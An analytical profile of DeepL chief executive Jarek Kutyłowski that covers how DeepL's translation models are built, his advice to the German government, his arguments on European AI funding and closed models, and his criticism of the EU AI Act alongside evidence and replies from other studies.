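# Jarek Kutyłowski of DeepL on European AI competitiveness, regulation and trust

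## Who Jarek Kutyłowski is, and what the EU AI Act requires

Jarek (Jarosław) Kutyłowski is a Polish-born computer scientist and the chief executive of DeepL, a company in Cologne best known for its online translator. DeepL calls its field language AI, meaning AI systems that translate, write or interpret speech, and competes with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kutyłowski has also advised the German chancellor on technology since November 2025, so interviewers ask him about much more than translation, including whether Europe can keep up in AI and whether the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, holds European companies back. They also ask why a business should trust an AI supplier with its documents, a question that became more pointed in 2026, when DeepL decided to use Amazon's cloud.

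Kutyłowski moved to Germany at 12 and started school there without speaking German, according to TNW's *Inside DeepL* (2024). In *DeepL*, an interview for the business site Pulse 2.0, he told Chowdhry (2025) that language was "never my strong subject". He was programming by the age of ten and later took a doctorate in computer science with an emphasis on mathematics, according to *#rp25 Speaker Jarowslaw Kutylowski* (2025), re:publica's announcement of his talk at its Berlin digital conference.

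Accounts of DeepL's founding differ in how much credit they give to other people. In the press release on his government appointment, DeepL (2025) describes itself as "Founded in 2017 by CEO Jarek Kutylowski". Contrary Research, an investor's research site, begins with Gereon Frahling, a former Google researcher. He and Leonard Fink founded Linguee, an online dictionary that shows words in sentences people have already translated, and Kutyłowski was its chief technology officer from 2012 to 2017. In 2016 he and his team began testing neural networks for translation, which he says started as a side project. The translator went online in August 2017, Linguee's company took the name DeepL, and Kutyłowski became chief executive only in 2019. Porta Polonica's *“A grounded visionary”. DeepL founder Jaroslaw Kutylowski* also places DeepL's beginnings within Linguee, but dates the launch to 2016,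 perhaps counting from the first experiments. "Founder" describes Kutyłowski's role in the product more accurately than his role in the company, because he led the team that built the translator at a firm Frahling and Fink had set up in 2008.

### What DeepL sells and how its translation works

DeepL earns its money mainly from subscriptions. Anyone can translate short texts for free, while companies pay for larger volumes, stronger security and an interface that lets their own software use the translator. The company has added DeepL Write, which improves a text's wording, and DeepL Voice, which has translated meetings and face-to-face conversations since November 2024. By September 2026, Voice could turn speech in one language into speech in another in more than 30 languages and imitate the speaker's voice in 14 of them, according to Technologist's *DeepL übersetzt jetzt auch Stimme, Tonfall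 und Emotionen* (2026). Another product, DeepL Agent, carries out office tasks on instruction and has little to do with translation.

DeepL's most important customers are businesses. Kutyłowski told TNW that demand is strongest in text-heavy work such as legal services. He gave Chowdhry the example of Deutsche Bahn, the German railway operator, which needed a translator that could handle railway jargon. DeepL reported more than 20,000 business customers in January 2024, more than 100,000 businesses, governments and other organisations that July, and more than 200,000 business customers in November 2025. The fivefold rise in the first six months looks more like a change in what DeepL counts than like new sales. The company does not publish its revenue. Investors put in $300 million in May 2024, valuing it at $2 billion. It had over 1,000 employees in November 2025, but Rhein-Zeitung's *Übersetzen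 mit eigenem Tonfall* (2026) reports that it had cut a quarter of its jobs by September 2026.

The translator itself is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its raw material is text that people have already translated. DeepL's crawlers search the web for documents that exist in two languages and assess how good the translations are, much as Linguee's crawlers did for the dictionary. Training then runs as a loop:

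1. The network receives a sentence in one language and produces a version in another.
2. The training program compares this version with the human translation of the same sentence.
3. Where the two differ, the program shifts the weights slightly, so that the human wording becomes more probable next time.

The network starts out unable to translate and translates well after training on many millions of texts. DeepL describes this loop as the standard method in public research. It attributes its own results to better-chosen data, a modified network design and additional training techniques that it does not name. Its engineers also train the network on text that exists only in the target language, which teaches it to write fluently. Kutyłowski told TNW that much of the work is getting this mixture right, because technical documents need accuracy and marketing texts need fluency.

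Comparing the network's output with existing translations has a limit, because most sentences have several good translations and the training data usually contains only one. So human experts judge the output itself, and engineers train the network further towards what the experts prefer, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. On German television in February 2025, Kutyłowski said this stage supplies "the last bit of quality", according to the English transcript of *Jaroslaw Kutylowski (DeepL) im Interview über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2025). DeepL says thousands of language specialists "tutor" its model.

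In July 2024 DeepL rebuilt its translator around a large language model, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The new system was still a specialised model, meaning one trained for one kind of task. DeepL built it in-house, on its own infrastructure, and first released it for English, German, Japanese and simplified Chinese. Kutyłowski told Lazzaro (2024), in *DeepL, long a leader in translation tech, finally embraces LLMs*, that "it was not clear for quite some time" whether such models were the way forward for translation.

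Outsiders cannot easily establish how much better a specialised model translates. DeepL said at the release that language experts in blind tests preferred its output 1.3 times as often as Google Translate's and 1.7 times as often as ChatGPT-4's. When Lazzaro asked about the method, the company declined to say even how many experts had taken part. An independent evaluation placed DeepL first across 13 language pairs in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. General models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked above DeepL on WMT24++, a 2025 benchmark of 55 languages and dialects, although the scoring was automatic. None of these comparisons covers the models on sale in late 2026.

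### The chancellor's Strategy Group

Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation (*Strategiekreis für Technologie und Innovation*), which the government calls its highest advisory body in this field, first met on 6 November 2025. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Arbeitsweise, Zusammensetzung und Ziele des „Strategiekreises für Technologie und Innovation“* (2026) contains the government's February 2026 reply to Green members of parliament, who had asked what that role meant in practice.

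According to that reply, the permanent members from the government are the chancellor, the head of the chancellery and the ministers for the economy, research and finance. DeepL's announcement adds the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. So does Cyberagentur, the federal cybersecurity research agency, whose research director attended the first meeting as a guest. Eight people from science and business form a steering committee:

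- Thomas Weber, chair, at the time president of the engineering academy acatech
- Holger Hanselka, president of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a network of applied research institutes
- Dietmar Harhoff, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition
- Jarosław Kutyłowski of DeepL
- Astrid Lambrecht, who heads the Jülich research centre
- Peter Leibinger, president of the industry federation BDI
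- Özlem Türeci, co-founder of the vaccine maker BioNTech
- Grazia Vittadini, chief technology officer of Lufthansa

The group has influence but cannot make decisions. The ministries examine its recommendations, which then go through the usual political process. It meets when needed and does not have to report to the Bundestag, and the government keeps its working papers confidential. The first meeting covered AI and innovation in the defence industry. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation Consults on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that the group discussed both topics again at its second meeting.

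When he joined, Kutyłowski predicted that the productivity gains from AI would exceed those from the internet and cloud computing. He said Germany had a strong industrial and scientific base but trouble putting AI to use at scale, and that it was "not too late" for the country to lead. He also said he was "representing the AI industry perspective". That is in some tension with the government's account that members serve in a personal capacity and are chosen partly for their independence of judgement. His advice is not public, so his interviews are the only guide to it.

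### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers companies anywhere that offer AI systems in the EU, and organisations in the EU that use such systems. Most of its duties depend on what a system is used for, so the same technology can face anything from almost no obligations to heavy regulation.

Article 5 bans a short list of uses, including harmful manipulation, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and scraping images indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases. It also bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

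Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it serves a purpose in one of eight areas the Act lists as sensitive, including education, hiring, access to essential services, law enforcement and border control. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside safety checks, such as a lift, or is itself such a product, as some medical devices are. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, and document how it works. The system must keep logs, allow effective human oversight, and be suitably accurate and secure. The developer must show that it meets these requirements before selling it. Organisations that use a high-risk system also have duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. Article 6 exempts some systems in the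 sensitive areas if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, an exception that matters for translation.

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply more widely. People must be told when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Developers must mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

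General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, have separate rules because their developers cannot know every use in advance. These developers must keep technical documentation, give information about their models to the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

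Lawmakers staggered the AI Act's start dates and later moved some of them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since July 2026.

| Start date | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses; a general duty to promote staff understanding of AI |
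| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

When Kutyłowski discussed regulation at re:publica in May 2025, only the provisions in the first row applied. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply, so any estimate of their cost, whether his or a critic's, is a forecast.

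### The interview record

Kutyłowski's public views come mostly from interviews and stage talks. Among those in German are conversations with the magazine *Stern* in 2023 and the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in 2024, the television interview of February 2025 on the stock market programme *Börse im Ersten*, and the re:publica talk, which Katharina Meyer hosted. English-language outlets have questioned him more often. After the TNW, Fortune and Pulse 2.0 pieces of 2024 and 2025 came four appearances in 2026:

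- In June he spoke at the Paris technology fair VivaTech for Euronews' *Why learn German when AI can talk for you, asks DeepL CEO* (2026).
- In July he argued for specialised models on the *Big Technology Podcast*.
- In September he discussed European sovereignty and the advantages of staying private on video for Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026).
- In October he told Politico that "we need our own models", a remark quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*.

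Kutyłowski gave his re:publica talk in German. The English text is an interpreted version, which conveys his argument fairly well but is a poor guide to his choice of words. The English transcript of the television interview appears to be machine-made and is garbled in places. For example, it has Kutyłowski answering "Definitely" when asked whether AI is a chance or a risk.

The hosts also differ in how hard they press Kutyłowski. Chowdhry printed his answers without challenge, including the claim that Google and ChatGPT translations need two to three times as many corrections as DeepL's. Lazzaro asked how DeepL had tested its model and reported the refusal to answer. Atomico, a venture capital firm, has invested in DeepL, so it has a financial interest in whatever it publishes about Kutyłowski. Its page on the company, *DeepL*, repeats the claim that DeepL's translation quality is the best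 in the world.

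## What Kutyłowski says Europe needs to compete in AI

Kutyłowski gave his fullest account of what Europe needs in his re:publica talk in May 2025 and an interview with DeepL's investor Atomico that June. He wants heads of government to publicly back technology, private investors to pay for it, and more people to risk founding companies. He would also like more of those companies to develop both their own AI models and the products that use them, as DeepL does.

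Kutyłowski thinks this can work mainly because of how DeepL started. In the June interview, *Atomico Presents* (2025), he recalls that neural networks forced the big technology companies to "throw away everything that they have" in translation around 2017, so a small firm in Cologne could start on equal terms with them. By this argument, Europe gets a new chance whenever the technology changes. But such a change can also hurt the previous winner, and DeepL had to rebuild its translator when large language models arrived.

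### Political backing, risk and a network of founders

Meyer, the host at re:publica, said ministry staff might still be in the audience and asked Kutyłowski what he would wish for. His "biggest ask", in the interpreted English of *re:publica 25* (2025), was more public attention for the technology industry, in a country that thinks of itself as industrial and export-oriented. He named France as the model, saying that Paris now has a reputation as a technology centre and that publicity is a cheap way to achieve something. A month later he told Atomico that prime ministers and presidents should say loudly that technology will shape their economies and that Europe has to take part.

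His own biography suggests why attention might matter. He studied at a very theoretical university in Poland and took his doctorate in Paderborn, and he had few founders to look up to in either place. Students in Silicon Valley watch their friends start companies, some of which fail, and learn that starting one is ordinary. Kutyłowski thinks European engineers are very able but too modest, and he wants more of them to turn down safe corporate jobs. He accepts that many start-ups will fail, and said at re:publica that if they didn't, it would mean founders weren't being daring.

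France is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Paris has Mistral as well as good publicity. Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models and was worth €21 billion in September 2026, according to Constantin. A successful company both attracts political attention and benefits from it, so the French case does not show how much the speeches achieved.

The tighter network Kutyłowski wants would make it easier for engineers to found start-ups, but also easier for them to leave one start-up for another nearby. He told Atomico that Europe's founders are scattered and would find things easier if they all lived in one city or around one campus. But in *Why DeepL wouldn't settle for "good enough" AI* (2025), an interview with Seb Johnson at the Slush start-up conference in Helsinki, he said DeepL had faced little competition for talent in its early years compared with companies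 in the big hubs.

### Private finance, and a letter asking for public money

Meyer also raised the idea of publicly financed models and asked whether DeepL had relied on international venture capital by choice or necessity. Kutyłowski said it was a conscious choice and called himself "a fan of the private market for financing". He thinks a company with a good idea, a good team and some proof of both should be able to find investors, and that failing to find them reflects on the company. A company with money can also get hardware, he said, since Nvidia will usually supply anyone who can pay.

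This argument applies well to a company like DeepL, whose translator began as a side project and could be shown to work early. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must spend enormous sums before they have any results, so the argument applies less well to them.

In November 2026 Kutyłowski and 58 other entrepreneurs and scientists asked for dedicated AI funding in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing". Their open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), is addressed to the EU's heads of government and the presidents of the European Council and the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*, lists the chief executives of DeepL, ElevenLabs and Lovable among the signatories, along with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The signatories name no figure,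 as IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) points out, but they compare the tens of billions of euros the EU has allocated to AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year.

Some of the letter fits what Kutyłowski said in 2025. The signatories want the public money to attract several times as much private investment, and they want pension funds and insurers to put more savings into growing European companies. At re:publica, Kutyłowski said he felt responsible to DeepL's investors partly because the money might be someone's retirement savings.

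Other demands fit less easily with his enthusiasm for markets. The signatories want governments to be "anchor customers", large and dependable buyers of European technology. Until the new budget starts, they want the EU to direct its existing IT spending towards European AI providers. That could help European companies, possibly including DeepL, win business they would otherwise lose to better or cheaper rivals. The letter has 59 signatories and may not match Kutyłowski's views exactly. Still, in 2025 he said the markets "work quite well", and in 2026 he signed a statement that too many promising companies must look to America for capital. The later position is more realistic if Europe is to build the most expensive models.

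### Why DeepL keeps its models closed

At re:publica, Meyer said she supports open source, the practice of publishing software so that anyone can use and change it. She said that DeepL uses publicly available data, such as the text of company websites, but has published no open models in return, and that its programming interface offers outsiders only limited features. She asked whether opening up might even help the company grow.

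Kutyłowski called the decision to keep DeepL's model closed "just economic calculus". Nearly every company is already a customer of Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which have far more money for research than DeepL. If DeepL published its model, these rivals could use it to match DeepL's translations without paying to develop it. DeepL would then lose the income that pays for its next model, and with it any chance of staying at the forefront. Keeping the model closed also lets DeepL decide what to sell and on what terms, including how many words a customer may translate in a day.

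His reasoning is sound if DeepL's model can do something its rivals' models cannot. That was easier to believe before general models ranked above DeepL on the WMT24++ benchmark. If rivals can already translate as well, they don't need DeepL's model, and keeping it secret protects much less income than he thinks.

He also treated openness as all or nothing, but developers can publish a model under a licence that restricts what others do with it. *Mistral-Chef*, a commentary by Cornelißen (2026) for the German site KIberblick, cites Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which anyone can download on the developer's conditions. DeepL could forbid competing translation services to use its model, or publish only an older version. Either would give researchers a model to work with at a lower commercial risk, though DeepL would have to police the licence.

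The daily word limit is an example of the control customers give up. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions remain available. He was warning Europe against dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, but DeepL, which is based in Cologne, makes the same decisions for businesses that rely on it.

### The bet on specialised models

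When Johnson asked whether the big general models were a threat, Kutyłowski conceded that good translation is "now the reality for everyone". He said DeepL had planned for this from the beginning, because it could never compete for ordinary users with the companies behind their phones and operating systems. It concentrates on businesses for which small differences in quality matter, such as whether a long contract needs one correction or none. Controlling the model also lets DeepL adapt it to a customer's rules, for example to help an American healthcare company keep its language compliant with Food and Drug Administration requirements.

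In July 2026 he made the case again on the *Big Technology Podcast*. According to a profile published with the transcript of *re:publica 25*, he argued on the podcast that purpose-built models can be more accurate, faster and cheaper than large general ones. He added that companies increasingly use model routers, programs that choose a suitable model for each request. Routers help DeepL because a customer can use a general model for most work and still send its contracts to a specialized one. They also make DeepL easy to replace, because the customer only has to change a setting once a general model translates as well for less money.

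The claims about speed and cost are plausible, since a smaller model needs less computation per sentence. The accuracy claim is more doubtful, because DeepL's blind tests and WMT24++ gave conflicting results, and neither directly measured how many corrections a business would save. A prospective customer could measure that fairly easily by having its reviewers correct several systems' translations of its own documents, without knowing which system produced each one.

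DeepL's recent products also suggest that specialisation has limits. In November 2025 Kutyłowski told Johnson that the company had expanded from about thirty languages to more than a hundred because customers wanted a single provider for all of them. Those customers could choose a general model for the same reason, since it can translate and do other work too. DeepL Agent moves the company further from specialisation. Kutyłowski describes it as useful for almost any administrative work, including finance and legal operations. "There's bigger fish to fry", he said of the move beyond language. In that market DeepL competes directly with the developers of general models, and its years of collecting translations are much less of an advantage.

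### Bruegel's case for adoption

Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what Europe should pay for. Its 2026 paper *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* argues that Europe will gain more from using the best AI available than from developing its own. The paper argues that a lead in AI development does not last, because computing becomes more efficient and competitors learn from one another's models. Bruegel cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its successful early-2025 model partly on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Bruegel would rather Europe work out how to raise productivity with AI, which it says even the United States has not managed.

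Distillation is also a problem for Kutyłowski's argument for closed models. DeepSeek reportedly copied from models that OpenAI had not published. Anyone who can use DeepL can likewise collect its translations and train a model on them, so keeping DeepL's model secret slows imitation but doesn't prevent it.

Bruegel also thinks the rules a developer has to follow matter more than its nationality, because European companies pursue profit like any others and may ignore European values to make money. Bruegel therefore opposes "buy European" rules and wants the EU to enforce its existing laws, including the AI Act, which Kutyłowski regards as an obstacle to adoption.

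Bruegel and Kutyłowski are closer on specialised models than this suggests. Bruegel wants Europe to adapt models to particular businesses using small, specific datasets, which is similar to what DeepL does for its corporate customers. Kutyłowski has always wanted companies to work on applications as well as research. In May 2025 he preferred private finance, a position closer to Bruegel's on state support than that of the letter he signed 18 months later.

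Kutyłowski and Bruegel disagree about who will profit from AI. According to Constantin, Kutyłowski told Politico in October 2026 that Europe needs "the whole value chain of AI" because otherwise others will capture much of the value. He pointed to software companies, which now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. Without European models, that money goes to the United States. Bruegel would reply that the productivity gains stay with whoever uses the software, and that competition between model developers keeps prices down. Who profits therefore depends largely on whether a few companies can keep charging high prices for the best models. They won't be able to if developers keep catching up with one another as quickly as Bruegel expects.

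Keeping a software company's budget in Europe, as in Kutyłowski's example, would take general models good enough at programming to compete with the American ones. DeepL's translation models do not meet that need, and Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European laboratory for general models unrealistic. Cornelißen, who reports Junestrand's view, warns that both camps are arguing from business interest, since Legora builds on models it buys, while Mistral sells models and is looking for more capital. The same caution applies to Kutyłowski because DeepL also sells AI.

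Supply is also in dispute. Mensch cites an American laboratory that suspended access to its strongest models in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to Europe. Good regulation does not protect a business from such a suspension. Bruegel allows for disruption by supporting open-source AI and enough European computing capacity to keep the economy running. Cornelißen suggests a cheaper precaution any company can take now, which is to write software that is not tied to one model and choose a replacement in advance. This would be worthwhile even if Europe had its own leading laboratory, because a business in Cologne using a model from Paris would still depend on another company, although one under European law.

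### How DeepL itself has fared

DeepL has followed most of Kutyłowski's advice. It raised private money, built its own models and sold them outside Europe from early on, so its results are some evidence of how well the advice works. Those results looked excellent in May 2025, when Meyer said the company had doubled in size in 15 months. By September 2026 it had cut a quarter of its jobs, which is at least 250 if the workforce had not already shrunk since November 2025. Rhein-Zeitung called the cuts painful and reported that DeepL was focusing more on AI for business customers.

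DeepL may have cut jobs because it hired too quickly during the boom, lost business to general models, or needed fewer people as AI did more of the work, so the cuts do not show that its strategy has failed. Each explanation would mean something different for other European companies, and revenue figures, which DeepL does not publish, would help to distinguish between them. Kutyłowski told Tech.eu in September 2026 that being private has a "lot of advantages", but it also makes his programme harder for outsiders to judge.

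Kutyłowski said at re:publica that private ownership has not spared him pressure. In November 2025, before the cuts, he told Johnson that the noise and uncertainty of the AI market had once made him lose faith for a while. He spoke of a bubble forming around the company and said a coach, his board and his investors had helped him through it.

Those investors come from Europe and the United States, with a small share from Asia. The company expanded first to Asia, then to the United States, and Kutyłowski told Johnson he was "very, very obsessed" with not limiting it to Europe. This makes sense for a technology company that needs a large market, but it complicates his argument about keeping value in Europe. A model built in Cologne brings research jobs and taxes to Germany, while part of any profit from selling the company or its shares would go to American investors. The 2026 letter's proposal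 to steer European pension savings into European companies addresses this problem more directly than anything he proposed in 2025.

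## Kutyłowski's case against the EU AI Act, and the replies

In his June 2025 interview, *Atomico Presents*, Kutyłowski ranked regulation second, after public support for technology, among the things he would like European politicians to change. He said regulation always hinders businesses in some way. His comments on the EU AI Act itself are brief, and they became sharper during 2025.

### From the May talk to the November headline

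At re:publica in May 2025, Kutyłowski said that people can build an AI company in Europe despite somewhat more bureaucracy, and called DeepL a great example. But he added that the more regulation a company faces, the more it "will probably go towards other markets", where progress is easier (re:publica, *DeepL Dive*, 2025, quoted from the English interpretation).

A month later, he named the AI Act and talked mainly about DeepL's customers. He told Atomico that DeepL was good at handling the law because such work is part of its business, but that its customers were "less willing to adopt AI technologies", so the European market was developing more slowly than others.

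In the autumn he again criticised the Act's demands on developers. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, quote him calling the Act's broad high-risk category and its duties "neither understandable nor feasible to implement". He objected to "extreme obligations imposed on developers" and said legislators were shifting responsibility onto them. He also considered it legally unclear which duties fall to the developer and which to the customer.

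Kutyłowski's bluntest statement appeared on 6 November 2025, the day the chancellor's Strategy Group first met. Table.Media's *The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act* (2025) took its headline from him and reported that he considers the Act a hindrance. The headline does not establish that he wants the law repealed, because he may not recommend the easiest way.

His tone hardened over these six months, but his emphasis changed more clearly than his opinion, since none of his earlier statements supports the Act. In June he said DeepL copes well, and in the autumn he said the duties are unworkable. These can both be true if few of DeepL's products are high-risk.

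### Cost, hesitation and relocation

Kutyłowski's three claims require different evidence. To show that the Act costs developers money, a study would have to count only spending that other laws and demanding customers don't already require. Evidence for the claim about customers would be lost or delayed contracts, or a comparison of similar businesses inside and outside the EU. The best evidence that the Act makes companies move abroad would be cases where they chose to hire or launch products elsewhere because of it.

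The claim about moving abroad has the least support. Since the Act also binds foreign sellers, a company that moves to the United States escapes it only by giving up its European customers. DeepL did expand into Asia, but in the May talk Kutyłowski attributed this to the high language barrier there and the volume of trade. An entrepreneur cited in *Piaskownice regulacyjne w obszarze AI* (2026), a study by the Polish government's IT agency, Centralny Ośrodek Informatyki, pointed out that Apple had held back some services in Europe because of regulation. That is a real loss for European users, although the entrepreneur did not say the regulation was the AI Act.

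### What a translation company has to do under the Act

The duties for general-purpose models probably do not apply to DeepL's translator. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model as probably general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. But it excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, and gives the example of a speech transcription model whose training took ten times as many operations.

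A translation-only model is very similar, and Kutyłowski told re:publica that DeepL's language models are "not generalist". DeepL Agent is harder to classify because it does many kinds of office work. The answer depends on what the underlying model can do and who developed it.

Translated text is also exempt from the duty to mark AI-generated content. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists AI-generated translations among the exceptions in the Commission's guidelines. Lara Translate, a DeepL competitor, says in its guide *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation* that they fall under an exception for systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, gives spelling and grammar correction as an example of exempt editing. That exemption should cover DeepL Write when it corrects a sentence, but it less clearly covers rewrites that change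 the meaning.

DeepL Voice is a harder case. Lara Translate describes the exception as covering translations of text, but Voice can speak a translation in an imitation of the speaker's voice. Artificial audio that resembles a real person is one of the main targets of the transparency rules, so DeepL may have to mark Voice's spoken output. The transition period for marking ended on 2 December 2026, according to Geekweek Interia's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*.

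Under the AI Act, whether a translation tool is high-risk depends on what people use it for. Kutyłowski made a similar distinction at re:publica, where he contrasted translating an email and checking it before sending it with translating a contract and signing it unchecked. He said that different uses need very different rules. But the Act's high-risk category concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, so a tool that mistranslated a delivery clause would not be high-risk for that reason, even if the error cost a company millions. The Act therefore treats an ordinary commercial contract much like an office email and leaves the parties to protect themselves.

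An asylum interview is different, because the Act lists the examination of asylum applications as a sensitive use. If the system gets a date or a place wrong, the applicant may seem to contradict an earlier statement and lose the case. The Act's preamble does say that preparatory tasks, such as translating initial documents, can be exempt. That exemption fits translating a birth certificate better than live interpreting, where the official may judge the applicant's credibility from the machine translation. The Act does not mention live interpreting, but a system sold for asylum interviews would probably be high-risk.

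If DeepL sold such a system, it would have the developer's duties. But if an asylum authority bought an ordinary translator and decided by itself to use it for interviews, Article 25 would shift the developer's responsibility to the authority as the customer, the reverse of what Kutyłowski complained about.

Most of DeepL's business looks more like the email and the contract. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says most AI systems pose limited or no risk. This supports Kutyłowski's remark that DeepL can handle the law. It also means a company that delays buying a translator because of the high-risk rules is usually worrying about duties it would not have.

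### What compliance costs

The most widely quoted cost figures concern products very unlike a translator. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, considers a company with 50 employees that makes a high-risk AI tool for machinery or medical devices. She puts its initial costs at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The €600,000 figure is doubtful because her footnote for it includes €300,000 in annual operating costs, along with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Half of the supposedly initial cost therefore recurs every year, at twice the annual maximum she gives in the article.

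The €31 billion appears only in her headline. It matches a 2021 estimate of what the law, as then drafted, would cost over its first five years. That estimate came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the heaviest costs fall only on high-risk systems, and only on companies that are not already doing much of the required work. DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate is €3.3 billion a year for the whole EU.

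Hacker and colleagues collected experiences rather than prices in their study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They held 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups and a workshop with 15 participants. The German AI Association, an industry body, gave them access to its networks. Kutyłowski was one of the interviewees, so the study does not independently support his opinion, but the other interviews help to test it.

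Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company that expects the Act to affect it, said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that Empion had always considered documentation part of good engineering. But she also called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies, so her evidence supports Kutyłowski's case for small developers but not for DeepL, which is too large.

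The online bank N26 found that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German banking rules it already follows, and complained about having to document the same things twice. But the overlap also suggests that a regulated bank has little new work to do, and that better coordination between the laws would remove much of the cost.

Most interviewees in the study wanted to refine the Act, and hardly any wanted to abolish it. The software company SAP said one European law was easier to follow than 27 national ones. This is a strong objection to the idea that having no AI Act would be easiest, because member states could then write their own laws, and a company like DeepL would have to follow all of them.

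### Whether customers hold back

Kutyłowski's claim about customers has more support, though the evidence that they worry is stronger than the evidence that they stop buying. Zerhusen told Hacker and colleagues that many users hesitate to introduce AI because they fear breaking the rules later. She added that Empion was not losing deals over this because it had learned to answer users' questions. Doreen Soeder of the medical software company Tiplu described tenders that require a product to meet all current and future laws that "may apply", which is hard for any supplier to promise.

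Some of this caution may help DeepL's largest competitors. The forklift maker Jungheinrich said big providers such as Microsoft take their obligations seriously, but it still sees major deficits among small and mid-sized suppliers. A nervous customer could easily choose Microsoft for that reason.

Bonefeld-Dahl gives a more direct example of a failed project. Animals kept triggering a factory's safety barriers at night and stopping production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell them from people. It abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. The example comes from a lobby group, which does not name the company. Some checking was also reasonable, because someone could be injured if the camera mistook a worker for an animal.

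Centralny Ośrodek Informatyki surveyed 229 Polish companies online in February 2026. Regulation and legal issues were the most common problem in introducing AI, named by 42%. Among the 197 respondents who had heard of the AI Act, 50% expected more bureaucracy and cost, while 57% expected it to ensure the safe and ethical use of data. Forty-one percent expected the Act to limit innovation, and 31% disagreed.

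These figures are weak evidence of how many customers the Act has put off. The agency recruited respondents largely through the digital ministry's social media and a working group on AI, and it warns that the sample is not representative. The sample also included only companies that used AI or planned to, so it left out any that had given up on using it. "Regulation and legal issues" could refer to data protection or copyright as easily as to the AI Act.

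AI adoption in the EU has meanwhile grown quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Growth might have been faster without the Act, so this does not refute Kutyłowski. But under the same law, the rate was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. Differences that large must come mostly from factors other than the Act, such as skills, company size or money.

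### The replies from Fortune and Carnegie

Two replies to the broader campaign against the Act appeared on the same day in May 2025. In the Fortune commentary *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) call the demand for AI deregulation a "red herring". Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and Sten Tamkivi is a venture capital investor. They write that founding a company takes ten minutes and about €200 in Estonia, but can take weeks in Belgium and cost more than €1,000 in notary fees alone. Hiring and raising money across borders are harder still. They would remove these obstacles and keep the AI safeguards.

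Much of their argument does not address Kutyłowski's complaint. They defend the safety rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which they say affect about ten very rich companies worldwide. He objects to the high-risk duties, which can apply to a start-up with a single product, and to the Act's effect on customers. Their description of the single market is more relevant to him, since cheaper expansion across borders would help the start-ups he wants to see.

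In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) argues that Europe's main obstacles are too little investment, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States.

Kutyłowski could accept most of this, because he has not called regulation Europe's biggest problem. Csernatoni also concedes that a reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors "whether justified or not". That reputation could also deter DeepL's customers. If they fear duties that do not apply to them, the quickest remedy is clear official guidance with examples from ordinary office software. Repealing the Act would also end the fear, but it would remove the protection for asylum seekers and job applicants.

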